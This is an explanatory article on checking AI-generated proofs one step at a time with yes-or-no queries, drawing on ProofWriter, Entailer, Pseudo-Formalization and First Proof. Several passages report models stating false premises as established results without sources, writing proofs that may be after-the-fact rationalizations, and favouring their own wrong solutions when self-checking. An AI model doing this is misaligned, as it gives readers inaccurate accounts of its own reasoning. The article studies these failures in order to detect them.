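# Checking generated proofs step by step with yes-or-no queries, and why an unverified step is not a wrong one

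## Generated proofs, their steps and what it means to verify them

A proof is an argument that leads from given statements to a conclusion, one inference at a time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write whole proofs in ordinary prose. A model can also check a proof step by step, which is called step-level verification. For each step, it receives the inference and the statements the inference relies on, then answers yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. The main alternatives are expert readers and proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check proofs written in a formal language.

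The need for checking has grown with the number of proofs, and referees can't read them as fast as models produce them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate of correctness, that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and that another 14 had needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model can now produce a decent result in less than an hour with little or no human help.

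The person who prompts a model may be unable to understand its argument, let alone verify it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, raised this problem in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) describe a growing use of other models as judges to meet the demand for checking. Mathematicians have been wary of relying on them too much. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of 32 mathematicians, states that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces the authors' responsibility for their claims.

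A well-written proof can still be wrong, and its writers may be slow to notice. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The company at first thought the model's proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

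### A theory of eight statements

Research proofs leave out a great deal, which makes them a poor place to learn what a step is. A toy example from Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, leaves out nothing. Suppose that these eight statements are all there is to go on (the gaps in the numbering are the paper's own):

- Fact 16: Charlie is blue.
- Fact 5: Charlie is big.
- Fact 1: Erin is young.
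- Fact 6: Dave is white.
- Rule 11: Anyone blue is kind.
- Rule 12: Anyone kind is young.
- Rule 18: Anyone both big and young is quiet.
- Rule 10: Anyone young and not kind is big.

Together they make up the theory, the full set of facts and rules from which a proof may draw. A fact describes one individual. A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion that holds whenever the conditions do. Is Charlie quiet? ProofWriter, the model that gives the paper its title, answers yes and supplies a proof:

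1. Charlie is blue (fact 16), so by rule 11 Charlie is kind.
2. Charlie is kind, so by rule 12 Charlie is young.
3. Charlie is big (fact 5) and young, so by rule 18 Charlie is quiet.

Each numbered line is a step, which is a single inference with its premises and the conclusion drawn from them. The premises of step 3 are fact 5, rule 18 and the statement "Charlie is young". Like "Charlie is kind", that statement is an intermediate conclusion, which one step derives and a later step uses. It does not appear in the theory.

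The depth of a proof is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion. Here the longest path starts at "Charlie is blue" and runs through three rules, so the depth is 3. Depth often differs from the number of steps. If "Charlie is big" were not a given fact and the proof had to derive it from another fact with one more rule, the proof would have four steps but still a depth of 3.

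Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The points are facts and rules. An arrow from a fact to a rule means that the fact helps to satisfy the rule's conditions, and an arrow from a rule to a fact means that the fact follows from the rule. No statement can therefore be used to prove itself. Charlie's proof has eight points (five facts, including the three conclusions, and three rules) and seven arrows. An earlier system called PRover also produced proof graphs, but without the intermediate conclusions. ProofWriter's graphs include them, which makes it possible to check single steps later because each step has a stated conclusion to ask about.

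The example belongs to a family of artificial datasets. For RuleTaker, Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson (2020) generated small logic programs and turned them into English with fixed sentence patterns. Models had to say whether a given statement was true. The ProofWriter datasets, from a paper that circulated in 2020 and appeared in a conference volume in 2021, fix some inconsistencies in how RuleTaker handles negation and include full proofs with intermediate conclusions. The five main sets have about 100,000 questions each and differ in the maximum depth a question can require: 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5. On the datasets' web page, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) give a typical item of depth 2: the cow is big, big things chase the dog, and if the cow chases the dog, it sees the rabbit, so the cow sees the rabbit.

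The datasets come in two versions, which treat missing information differently. The closed-world assumption makes whatever the theory cannot prove false, while the open-world assumption makes whatever it can neither prove nor disprove unknown. For example, the eight statements neither prove nor disprove that Dave is kind, so the closed-world answer is "false" and the open-world answer is "unknown". Charlie's proof is the same under both assumptions. The choice matters for proofs that use a rule like rule 10, whose condition "not kind" can hold in a closed world merely because kindness cannot be proved.

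This material is simple compared with the mathematics of 2026, and the models that Tafjord and colleagues trained on it are long out of date. The datasets still offer certainty about the right answer, because the theories are small enough for a program to list every correct proof of every question, even though some questions in the deepest set have more than 3,000 proofs.

### Right answers, valid steps and true premises

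"The proof is correct" can mean several things, and one can easily be true without the others. For example, a one-line proof argues that Charlie is big and therefore, by rule 18, quiet. The answer is right, but the step is bad because rule 18 also requires Charlie to be young, which the argument never establishes.

Systems can do well on answers and much worse on proofs. Tafjord and colleagues scored the two separately, and counted a proof as right only if its graph exactly matched a correct one (ignoring intermediate conclusions, for a fair comparison with PRover). On questions of depth 5, PRover got 99.3% of the answers and 65.1% of the proofs right. ProofWriter got the same share of answers right but 86.4% of the proofs, a difference that answer scores alone would not have shown.

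A valid step may start from a false premise. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, tested this using small generated hierarchies of concepts. Some were made up, some were true to life, and some arranged real words at random, which produced sentences such as "All mammals are cats". They then translated each sentence of a model's written reasoning into formal logic and computed whether it followed from earlier ones. If Fae is a mammal and all mammals are cats, then Fae is a cat. A checker that rejects this step because not all mammals are cats has checked whether the premise is true instead of whether the conclusion follows from it.

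Most of the steps in the experiment were valid, even in the proofs that failed. The largest version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, usually first went wrong by taking a valid step that didn't help prove the target statement, and it often failed to return to a useful line of reasoning. A proof can therefore fail to reach the statement it was supposed to prove even when every step is valid.

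False premises are a more serious problem in research mathematics, where nobody gives the model a complete list of what it may assume. The first question in First Proof was, roughly, whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent, but one model wrote a purported proof that they are. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) traces the error to the model's assumption that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, which is false in three dimensions. The model introduced this assumption as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", gave no source or derivation, and reasoned correctly from there. A check limited to whether each conclusion follows from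 its premises would have passed everything after the assumption.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that each contained at least one unsupported claim that the argument depended on. The sample is small and the model is weaker than those First Proof tested, so the result gives little idea of how common the fault is in the best systems. The First Proof case shows that the fault occurs in those systems too.

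This kind of error is much less likely with Charlie. The facts and rules are true by stipulation, and a program can look up whether a premise is among them. The only other premises are intermediate conclusions, each as reliable as the steps that lead to it.

### Writing a proof at once or building it up

Tafjord and colleagues trained two kinds of ProofWriter, both starting from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. The all-at-once version takes the theory and the question and outputs a single string of text. The string gives the answer, then the entire proof, written backwards from the final conclusion, and then the wording of each conclusion in the proof.

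In this arrangement, the model gives its answer before it writes the proof. The proof may reflect how the model reached the answer, or it may be a plausible-looking rationalization with steps that the same model would not accept if queried about them one at a time.

The iterative version generates conclusions without being given the question. The model receives the theory and produces one conclusion that follows by a single rule, along with the facts and the rule it used. A simple program adds the conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, until the model outputs that nothing more follows. On the eight statements, under the open-world assumption, a correct run takes four rounds. The first three produce "Charlie is kind", "Charlie is young" and "Charlie is quiet", and the fourth reports that nothing more follows. The program then looks for the question among the conclusions. If it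 finds the statement, the answer is "true", and the program assembles the proof from the recorded steps. If it finds the negation, the answer is "false". If it finds neither, the answer is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one.

This is a wasteful way to answer one question, since the model derives everything it can before anyone looks for the answer. The growing theory can also exceed the model's input limit, which was 512 tokens (word fragments) by default. But the model inferred every step in the finished proof as a separate task, so asking it afterwards whether each step holds would add little, and Tafjord and colleagues count the iterative proofs as verified by construction. When the model generates a proof all at once, it doesn't infer each step separately. Those steps therefore need a separate check, and the share of proofs that pass it drops sharply once the proofs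 are deeper than those in training.

In a proof that is "verified by construction", each step is an inference the model actually made, but that inference can still be wrong. For about one in twenty of the closed-world test questions, the iterative model's proof matched none of the correct ones.

### Verified, refuted and unverified

The checker is the model or program that judges each step. A step is verified if the checker answered that it follows, and a proof is verified if all its steps are. The checker's answer can be mistaken. A step is refuted if a person or program has shown a specific error in it, such as a counterexample or a false statement. "Unverified" means only that the checker has not answered that the step follows. The step may be right, wrong or undecided. Tafjord and colleagues likewise note that an unverified proof is not necessarily wrong.

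Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, separates unverified steps from wrong ones by having a model work through a proof and keep a status for each step. Every step begins as "open". It becomes "verified" once the model has written out a more detailed derivation and supported every outside result in it with a proof or a precise citation. To mark a step "flawed", the model must produce what Sun calls an explicit flaw witness, for example an exact false statement or a theorem applied where its conditions fail. The model then re-examines the supposed flaw, and if it is only a quibble about wording or convention, the step goes back to "open". A step that is too hard for the model to complete also stays "open" rather than being marked "flawed".

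Charlie's proof gives an example of each. If a checker answers no to step 2, from "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is young", and gives no reason, the step is unverified. It is still correct, because it follows from rule 12. The shortcut from "Charlie is big" and rule 18 to "Charlie is quiet" is refuted, because if Charlie were big, old and noisy, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. But the eight statements imply that Charlie is quiet, as the three-step proof shows.

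## Turning a proof into separate yes-or-no questions

Checking a generated proof one step at a time takes five operations:

1. Cut the proof into steps, each with a single conclusion.
2. List the premises each step uses, whether they are given facts, rules or intermediate conclusions.
3. Write one question per step. It contains the premises and the conclusion, so that the checker can answer it without the rest of the proof.
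4. Ask each question in a fresh context, a new session in which the checker sees neither the full proof nor the other questions.
5. Record the answer for that step.

ProofWriter's output takes care of the first two operations, because its proof graph already gives the premises and conclusion of every step. Tafjord and colleagues put the questions to ProofWriter itself, which can judge a statement as well as prove one. Its input has a question field, which holds the statement to judge, and a context field, which holds numbered sentences. Normally the context is a whole theory. For a check, it contains only the facts and the rule that the step cites. Charlie's proof becomes three questions:

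- Question: Charlie is kind. Context: sent1: Charlie is blue. sent2: If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Question: Charlie is young. Context: sent1: Charlie is kind. sent2: Kind people are young.
- Question: Charlie is quiet. Context: sent1: Charlie is big. sent2: Charlie is young. sent3: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

The correct answer to each question is "true", which counts as a yes. These questions are easy for ProofWriter, which classified about 99.9% of statements correctly when the proof took a single rule, even when it was given a whole theory.

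The question of whether Charlie is young takes "Charlie is kind" as given, although the theory doesn't contain it. A yes therefore means only that Charlie is young if Charlie is kind. The three answers have to be combined to show that Charlie is quiet, but the questions can be asked in any order, or all at once.

Leaving out the rest of the theory also makes the question test whether the cited premises alone imply the conclusion. If the context held all eight statements, the checker would be right to answer "true" for the bad shortcut from "Charlie is big" and rule 18 to "Charlie is quiet", because the theory does imply that Charlie is quiet. The bad step would then pass. With only the two cited premises in the context, "true" is no longer the right answer.

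Checkers don't always give a clear yes or no. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) counted replies such as "not applicable" as a yes. This makes the checker more likely to accept a wrong step but less likely to reject a correct one. *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial by the research organisation Ought, instead records the probability that the model answers "Yes". In its worked example, 16 people share 96 cookies, and the model gave the step "96/16 = 6" a probability of only 0.51, a near-even split that recording only a yes would have hidden.

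### Does it follow, and is it true?

Ought prompts the checker to say whether a step is "correct", assuming that the previous steps are. The prompt doesn't specify whether "correct" means that the inference is valid or that the statements are true. For Charlie, only the inference needs checking, but when a model supplies its own premises, the checker also needs to judge whether they are true.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a question-answering system that uses its own model to check both premises and inferences. Entailer turns each candidate answer into a statement, such as "A paperclip is made of metal". The model then generates premises that might support the statement, such as "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". In separate queries, the system asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises together entail the statement.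 Each answer is a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. In this example, the premise that a paperclip is made of steel scored 0.995 and the inference scored 0.998. The paper uses "belief" only to mean a statement for which the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

The system generates up to six such arguments for an answer, discards those with premises or inferences that the model does not accept, and keeps the one with the highest product of scores. It then tries to support the premises in the same way, and keeps the extra layer only if it raises the score. This works well when the model is unsure of a statement but confident about the reasons for it. For example, Entailer's model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

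The model needed training to distinguish whether the premises are true from whether the conclusion follows from them. An early version generated an argument that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid, but the premise that animals have six legs is false. Crowdworkers labelled the premises and the inference separately in 3,673 arguments for wrong answers, and these labels became training data.

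On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Entailer's best configuration got 75.2% and 75.4% right, against 75.2% and 74.1% when the same model judged the candidate answers directly. Producing arguments therefore didn't reduce accuracy and barely raised it. Six annotators also compared 100 of Entailer's one-step arguments with explanations from Macaw, another question-answering system. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's arguments and 34% of Macaw's, and that about 90% of Entailer's premises were correct. The comparison used only questions with correct answers, which probably makes both systems look better than they are.

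Tafjord and colleagues looked at 51 questions where the direct answer was right but Entailer's was wrong. A third of the failures came from a false premise that the model accepted, such as the claim that plants grow closer together as water gets scarcer. Asking a model whether its premises are true only removes the falsehoods that it recognizes. Nearly half of the failures came from bad reasoning that had passed the model's own check.

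Checking a research proof requires both questions, at least for results the proof takes from elsewhere. The First Proof argument about the Gaussian free field relied on a false equivalence. Asking whether that equivalence was true would at least have targeted the error, though the model might well have answered yes.

### How much of the proof to show

Ling and colleagues tested how much the choice of context matters. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write solutions in a format they call Natural Program. The model numbers the statements in the problem, then numbers its own steps, noting after each number which earlier statements the step uses. A program can then extract a single step with its premises and request a yes-or-no answer about that step.

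The test used six sets of problems, mostly arithmetic, with 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions from each. Human annotators decided which were which.

| What the checker saw | Valid solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with only its premises, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |
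| One step with only its premises, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |

When given a whole solution, the model answered yes nearly every time. Splitting the solution into steps helped a little, and removing irrelevant statements helped more. The worked example in the prompt mattered at least as much as removing those statements, since average accuracy fell back to 53% without it. The gain also depended on the task. The checker got 84% right on both valid and flawed solutions to grade-school word problems, but it stayed at 51% when the task was to join the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because each step in that task depends on all the steps before it, so there are no irrelevant statements to remove.

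A short context makes wrong citations visible. In one solution, the model correctly computed April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but cited only the statement that April had 0.35 inches less than March. The step failed the check because the 0.81 came from a statement the model hadn't cited. The final answer was still correct, so discarding this solution made the reasoning cleaner but, if anything, made the answers slightly worse. Misreadings are harder to catch. When asked how many pennies a girl had, the model converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies, and the step passed the check. "Pennies" can mean coins or a unit of money, and the step alone doesn't show which is meant.

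Most proofs don't cite the premises for each step, so the first task is to find them. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) also used a model for this in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. The larger models they tried found around 90% or more of the premises. They often listed unnecessary ones too, but a distracting extra premise does less harm than a missing one, which can make a correct step impossible to verify.

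Checking a step against these premises alone again worked better than showing the checker everything up to that step. On competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy in labelling steps rose from 66.5% to 76.5%. The gain came from flawed solutions. On correct solutions, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and that of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. A weak checker given only the premises therefore flags many correct steps as wrong. Differences of a few points mean little, because the reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 error labels they inspected.

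The premise links also help find what Mukherjee and colleagues call "accumulation errors", which are steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a wrong premise. Once a step has failed, a program can follow the links and mark everything that depends on it, without asking a model.

### The size of a step and what it leaves unsaid

The first two steps about Charlie could be combined into one: Charlie is blue, so by rules 11 and 12 Charlie is young. The conclusion still follows, but the checker has to infer "Charlie is kind" on its own. Smaller steps make each question easier to answer, but they require more questions, and each question is another chance of a false alarm.

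Sun lets the model decide how to split the proof as it goes. If a step contains several nontrivial inferences, the model replaces it with smaller steps and checks each separately. Sun compared this method with a cruder one, in which the same model judged one sentence after another, on 21 proofs for First Proof problems. The cruder method accepted 9 of the 11 valid proofs and rejected 9 of the 10 flawed ones. Sun's method accepted 8 of the valid proofs and rejected all 10 flawed ones. Each method judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, compared with about 15 when the same model read the whole proof at once. The sample is far too small to show which of the two methods is better, but splitting the proof at all seems to have helped.

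Even a small step leaves things out. Sun sorts what a step may rely on into three sets: Γ, the statements available from the proof itself; Σ, results from elsewhere; and T, trivial background such as basic logic and algebra. A step with conclusion *a* is valid if *a* follows from Γ and Σ using T. Items in Σ need a proof or a citation and those in T don't, so what must be justified depends on what counts as trivial. Ling and colleagues allow common knowledge to go unstated, such as the fact that November has 30 days, but expect the checker to flag a step that gives it 29.

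Proofs in research mathematics may rely on common knowledge that a checker lacks. One valid First Proof argument needed a certain subgroup of a Lie group to be linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Specialists assume this by convention. Sun's model lacked the convention and did not add the assumption, so the proof failed the check. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the same proof passed. The question should therefore state the conventions of the field, although this requires somebody who knows them.

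Temporary assumptions are easier to get wrong. A proof that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every integer *n* can be split into two cases. If *n* is even, the product has an even factor. If *n* is odd, then *n* + 1 is even, so the product also has an even factor. The question about the first case must include "*n* is even", but the question about the second must leave it out, because a checker given both "*n* is even" and "*n* is odd" would have contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows. The last question asks whether the result holds for every integer, given the two conditional results and the fact that every integer is even or odd.

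Proofs by contradiction pose another problem. They assume something false and derive consequences until two of them contradict each other, so many of their intermediate conclusions are also false. If the question for each step is "Is this true?", the checker will reject valid steps. The question has to be whether the conclusion follows under the assumption.

Recent systems that prepare proofs for Lean handle this in two ways. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) prompts for very small steps that repeat every assumption they need, and for separate lemmas instead of case splits, contradiction and induction. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model rewrite the proof as a tree. Each node holds the assumptions in force and the statement still to prove. A case split starts new branches, so an assumption made in one branch never carries over to another.

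### Who should answer

Tafjord and colleagues had ProofWriter check its own proofs to find out whether it would confirm the steps it had written. Only the model that wrote the proof can answer that question, but it is a poor choice for checking whether the proof is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how models check their own solutions, those from the same model family and those from other families. Models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. The strongest reasoning models gained least from checking their own work, partly because they already did so while solving the problem, and gained most from a checker from another family.

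Training can change this. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions after practice, and the skill carried over to other models' solutions. Both papers deal with whole solutions. For questions about single steps, a fresh context and a short list of premises may weaken the bias, but a model that gets a theorem wrong will probably get it wrong in a new session too. It is safer to use a second family of models where one is available.

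### Pseudo-Formalization

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) develops the method furthest. A model rewrites a proof as a series of modules, then checks each one separately. A module has premises *P*, a conclusion *c* and a proof π of *c* from *P*, all in ordinary mathematical prose. It is usually larger than one of Charlie's steps because it contains a short argument. The question is therefore whether this argument establishes the conclusion, so a module can fail even when its conclusion follows from its premises.

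The modules are connected by a dependency graph and by a record of inherited scope. The dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another whenever the proof of the first uses the conclusion of the second. As in ProofWriter, the arrows must not form a loop. Scope is inherited when a sentence such as "In this section, let *S* be a vector space" allows everything in the section to use *S* without introducing it again. A module can therefore use its own premises and those of every module that encloses it. Each module has at most one immediate parent enclosing it, so it cannot inherit two conflicting settings.

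The proof about *n*(*n* + 1) shows how the two differ. The theorem becomes a module with the premise "*n* is an integer" and encloses two lemmas, one that adds the premise "*n* is even" and one that adds "*n* is odd". The lemmas inherit "*n* is an integer" from the theorem, while the theorem's proof depends on the lemmas.

For each module, the checker receives all available premises, the conclusion, the proof, and the premises and conclusions of any modules that the proof uses. It may assume that those modules are correct, but it must confirm that their premises hold where the proof uses them, for example that *n* is even where the proof applies the lemma for even numbers. The checker replies either "correct" or "incorrect". If it replies "incorrect", it also describes the error and classifies it as a genuine gap, a harmless omission or a mistake that a small local change would repair.

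Keeping the modules short limits how much the checker has to read. Suppose that the premises, conclusion and proof of a module each have length at most *L*, and that scopes nest at most *D* deep. A module then has at most *D* enclosing modules and uses at most *L* others, since mentioning one takes at least a character. Barkallah and colleagues conclude that a query needs a context of length at most proportional to *L*(*L* + *D* + 1), however many modules the proof has. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, but the hope is that models make fewer mistakes on short inputs.

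One example is an attempted solution of Problem 6 from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier part of the solution shows that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. Lemma 5.1 then treats this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of *S* had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, so the step is refuted as well as unverified. The error is easy to miss in a long solution because the two statements sound alike and appear far apart. The query for Lemma 5.1 puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the checker caught the error.

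Another model call, the calibrator, turns the reported errors into a final verdict. It receives these reports with the original and rewritten proofs, and decides which reported errors are genuine errors in the original. It can also add errors that the checks missed. Users can state in words how strict it should be, so the same reports can serve a referee who wants every minor error listed and a reader who cares only whether the theorem still holds.

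### Results on three sets of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared the whole procedure with a single query in which the same model reads the original proof and lists its errors. They ran both methods several times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. More runs therefore catch more errors and raise more false alarms.

Hard2Verify, a benchmark of competition mathematics, provided 200 generated proofs with 1,860 labelled steps. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

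The second test used research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The main text reports 100 papers with 109 known errors, although an appendix describes a selection that ends with 35 papers. The model read the version from before the correction. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than the single query did and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. After eight runs, though, both methods had missed roughly 40% of the errors. The number of false alarms is uncertain, since some of the unmatched objections may point to real errors that the authors never noticed. On a subset of 35 papers, the advantage held for both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4, so the method doesn't seem to help only weak models.

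The third set came from the second round of First Proof, where mathematicians had refereed the submissions. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in all. Each method had to locate the errors and explain them. With GPT-5.5, one run of Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and one run of the single query found 54%. About three quarters of each method's objections matched an error that the referees had found. Further runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's share to 71% and hardly helped the single query. With only 24 errors, the gap after one run comes to about three errors, and three correct proofs are too few to measure how often Pseudo-Formalization rejects a correct one.

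The researchers also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using Hard2Verify:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewritten proof, judged in one query without separate checks | Better than the single query on the original, worse than the full procedure |
| Separate checks, every objection accepted without the calibrator | Worse than the single query |
| Original steps judged one by one, whole solution in view | Fewer errors found; six runs, or about 56 queries per solution, to find as many as the single query did in one run |
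| Original steps judged one by one, only the problem statement in view | Worse still, with more errors missed and a larger share of false alarms |

Asking many small questions is evidently not enough. The solutions averaged 9.3 original steps and 9.9 modules, so the number of questions was nearly the same, but checking modules with explicit premises worked much better than checking each step alone. Part of the poor score for isolated steps comes from the benchmark, however. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, which a checker can't detect without seeing the earlier step.

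The calibrator result is a bigger problem for the basic five-step procedure, which only records each answer. Taken at face value, the objections to single modules were a worse guide than one reading of the whole solution. Many were about minor points or problems introduced by the rewriting, so someone has to check them against the original proof.

### When rewriting changes the proof

When a model rewrites a proof step, it may change what the step says. Suppose a model is given the shortcut "Charlie is big, so by rule 18 Charlie is quiet" and adds the missing premise "Charlie is young". The checker accepts the new step because it is valid, but the original step was wrong. A rewrite can also damage a good proof by dropping a condition or strengthening a claim, and the checker then rejects a step the author never wrote.

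Barkallah and colleagues instruct the rewriting model not to repair anything, and use another query to compare each module with the original text. If the comparison finds a difference in meaning, the model tries again, up to three attempts in total. After that, the check goes ahead even if differences remain. Leaving out the comparison cut the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse, perhaps because the calibrator catches some of the same problems when it returns to the original text.

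Sun's instructions keep the steps closer to the original proof. Every original sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in the record of at least one step, and the model may not verify a step by replacing the author's argument with a different one.

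## How the share of verified proofs falls with depth

Tafjord and colleagues trained the all-at-once version of ProofWriter on questions of depth 3 or less, then gave it questions of depth up to 5 and had it check its own proofs. For comparison, they trained a second copy on questions of depth up to 5. The test had about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5, plus 8,000 that have no proof. They ran everything under both the open-world and closed-world assumptions.

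One theory of 20 statements about a tiger, a lion, a dog and a mouse gives an idea of what depth 5 involves. The question is whether the lion is not nice, and the proof takes five rules:

1. The tiger chases the lion, so the tiger is big.
2. The tiger is big, so it visits the dog.
3. The tiger chases the lion and visits the dog, so it chases the dog.
4. The tiger chases the dog, so it is not red.
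5. The lion visits the tiger, which is not red, so the lion is not nice.

The copy trained to depth 3 had no training questions that needed more than three rules in a row. In each cell of the table below, the first percentage is for the closed world and the second is for the open world. A proof counts as verified here only if it is also correct, so the percentages exclude wrong proofs whose steps all passed.

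| Depth | Answers right, trained to depth 3 | Proofs correct, trained to depth 3 | Proofs verified, trained to depth 3 | Proofs verified, trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.6 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 99.4 |
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.7 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 99.7 |
| 2 | 99.4 / 99.8 | 98.2 / 98.8 | 98.2 / 98.6 | 98.3 / 98.6 |
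| 3 | 99.2 / 99.8 | 93.4 / 94.5 | 93.2 / 94.3 | 95.8 / 96.8 |
| 4 | 95.4 / 99.3 | 69.9 / 71.4 | 66.7 / 66.1 | 92.9 / 94.6 |
| 5 | 72.9 / 93.7 | 27.4 / 35.1 | 13.8 / 16.4 | 89.3 / 90.8 |
| All | 96.6 / 99.0 | 88.9 / 90.2 | 87.2 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 97.9 |

(At depth 1 in the closed world, slightly more proofs are verified than correct, which should be impossible. The difference amounts to about two questions.)

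The model trained to depth 3 does well on every measure up to that depth. In the closed world, its verified share then drops from 93.2% to 66.7% at depth 4 and 13.8% at depth 5. In the open world, answer accuracy shows almost no sign of this decline. At depth 5 the model still answers 93.7% of questions correctly, but only 35.1% of its proofs are correct and 16.4% are verified. It therefore answers more than three quarters of these questions correctly without giving a verified proof.

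A model can get more answers right than another but fewer proofs. At depth 5, a much smaller T5 model, with 770 million parameters and the same training, got more closed-world answers right than the large one (92.3% against 72.9%) but fewer proofs (12.4% against 27.4%).

### Why half of the correct proofs failed the check

The model trained to depth 3 could verify more than 90% of its correct proofs at depth 4, but at depth 5 only 47% in the open world and 50% in the closed world.

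False alarms can't account for the decline with depth. ProofWriter almost never misjudges a single-rule question, so a proof with five correct steps should fail the check only about one time in 200. Steps that depend on something not being provable make closed-world checks incomplete, but they aren't the reason either, because the shortfall is at least as large in the open world, which has no such steps.

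Tafjord and colleagues attribute the gap between correct and verified proofs to the intermediate conclusions. They say a correct proof passes verification if the model has written these conclusions correctly. This can explain the gap only if the correctness score doesn't depend on the content of the intermediate conclusions. The paper states such a scoring rule for its comparison with PRover. It doesn't repeat the rule for this experiment, but the size of the gap suggests that the same rule applied.

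The format of the proofs makes such a slip easy, because the proof itself refers to the conclusions only by labels such as "conc2", and their wording comes last. In Charlie's proof, conc2 is "Charlie is young". Suppose that the model gets the whole structure right but then writes "Charlie is white" for conc2. The facts, the rules and the arrows between them are unchanged, so the proof still scores as correct. The three questions now come out differently:

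- Does "Charlie is kind" follow from "Charlie is blue" and the rule that anyone blue is kind? Yes.
- Does "Charlie is white" follow from "Charlie is kind" and the rule that kind people are young? No.
- Does "Charlie is quiet" follow from "Charlie is big", "Charlie is white" and the rule that anyone big and young is quiet? No, because nothing says that Charlie is young.

One wrong word invalidates two of the three steps, the one that draws the conclusion and the one that uses it. A program could repair the proof by applying the rules in the order the structure gives, but the checker correctly rejects both steps as written. If this happened at depth 5, the verified share is the better guide to how many proofs a reader could follow.

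### A sudden drop, not a steady loss

Errors accumulating with each extra rule explain very little of the drop. Suppose the model handles each level of depth correctly with the same probability *q*, independently of the other levels. The share of verified proofs at depth *d* is then *q* to the power *d*. In the closed world, the share at depth 3 is 0.932, so *q* is the cube root of 0.932, or about 0.977. This predicts 91% at depth 4 and 89% at depth 5, but the observed shares were 66.7% and 13.8%.

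A depth-5 proof may branch and have many more than five steps, so the calculation could understate how far steady accumulation would lower the pass rate. But the number of steps is limited, because the closed-world theories in the deepest set imply at most 21 new statements each. Even a proof that derived all 21, at a pass rate of 0.977 per step, would pass about 61% of the time. A proof would need around 84 steps to bring the pass rate down to 13.8%.

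The copy trained to depth 5 is a useful control because it took the same test. The same calculation, fitted to its 95.8% at depth 3, predicts 93% at depth 5, and the copy reached 89.3%. So depth-5 proofs were only a little harder than steady accumulation would suggest for a model that had seen proofs of that depth in training. The other copy mainly lacked the ability to write proofs longer than its training examples.

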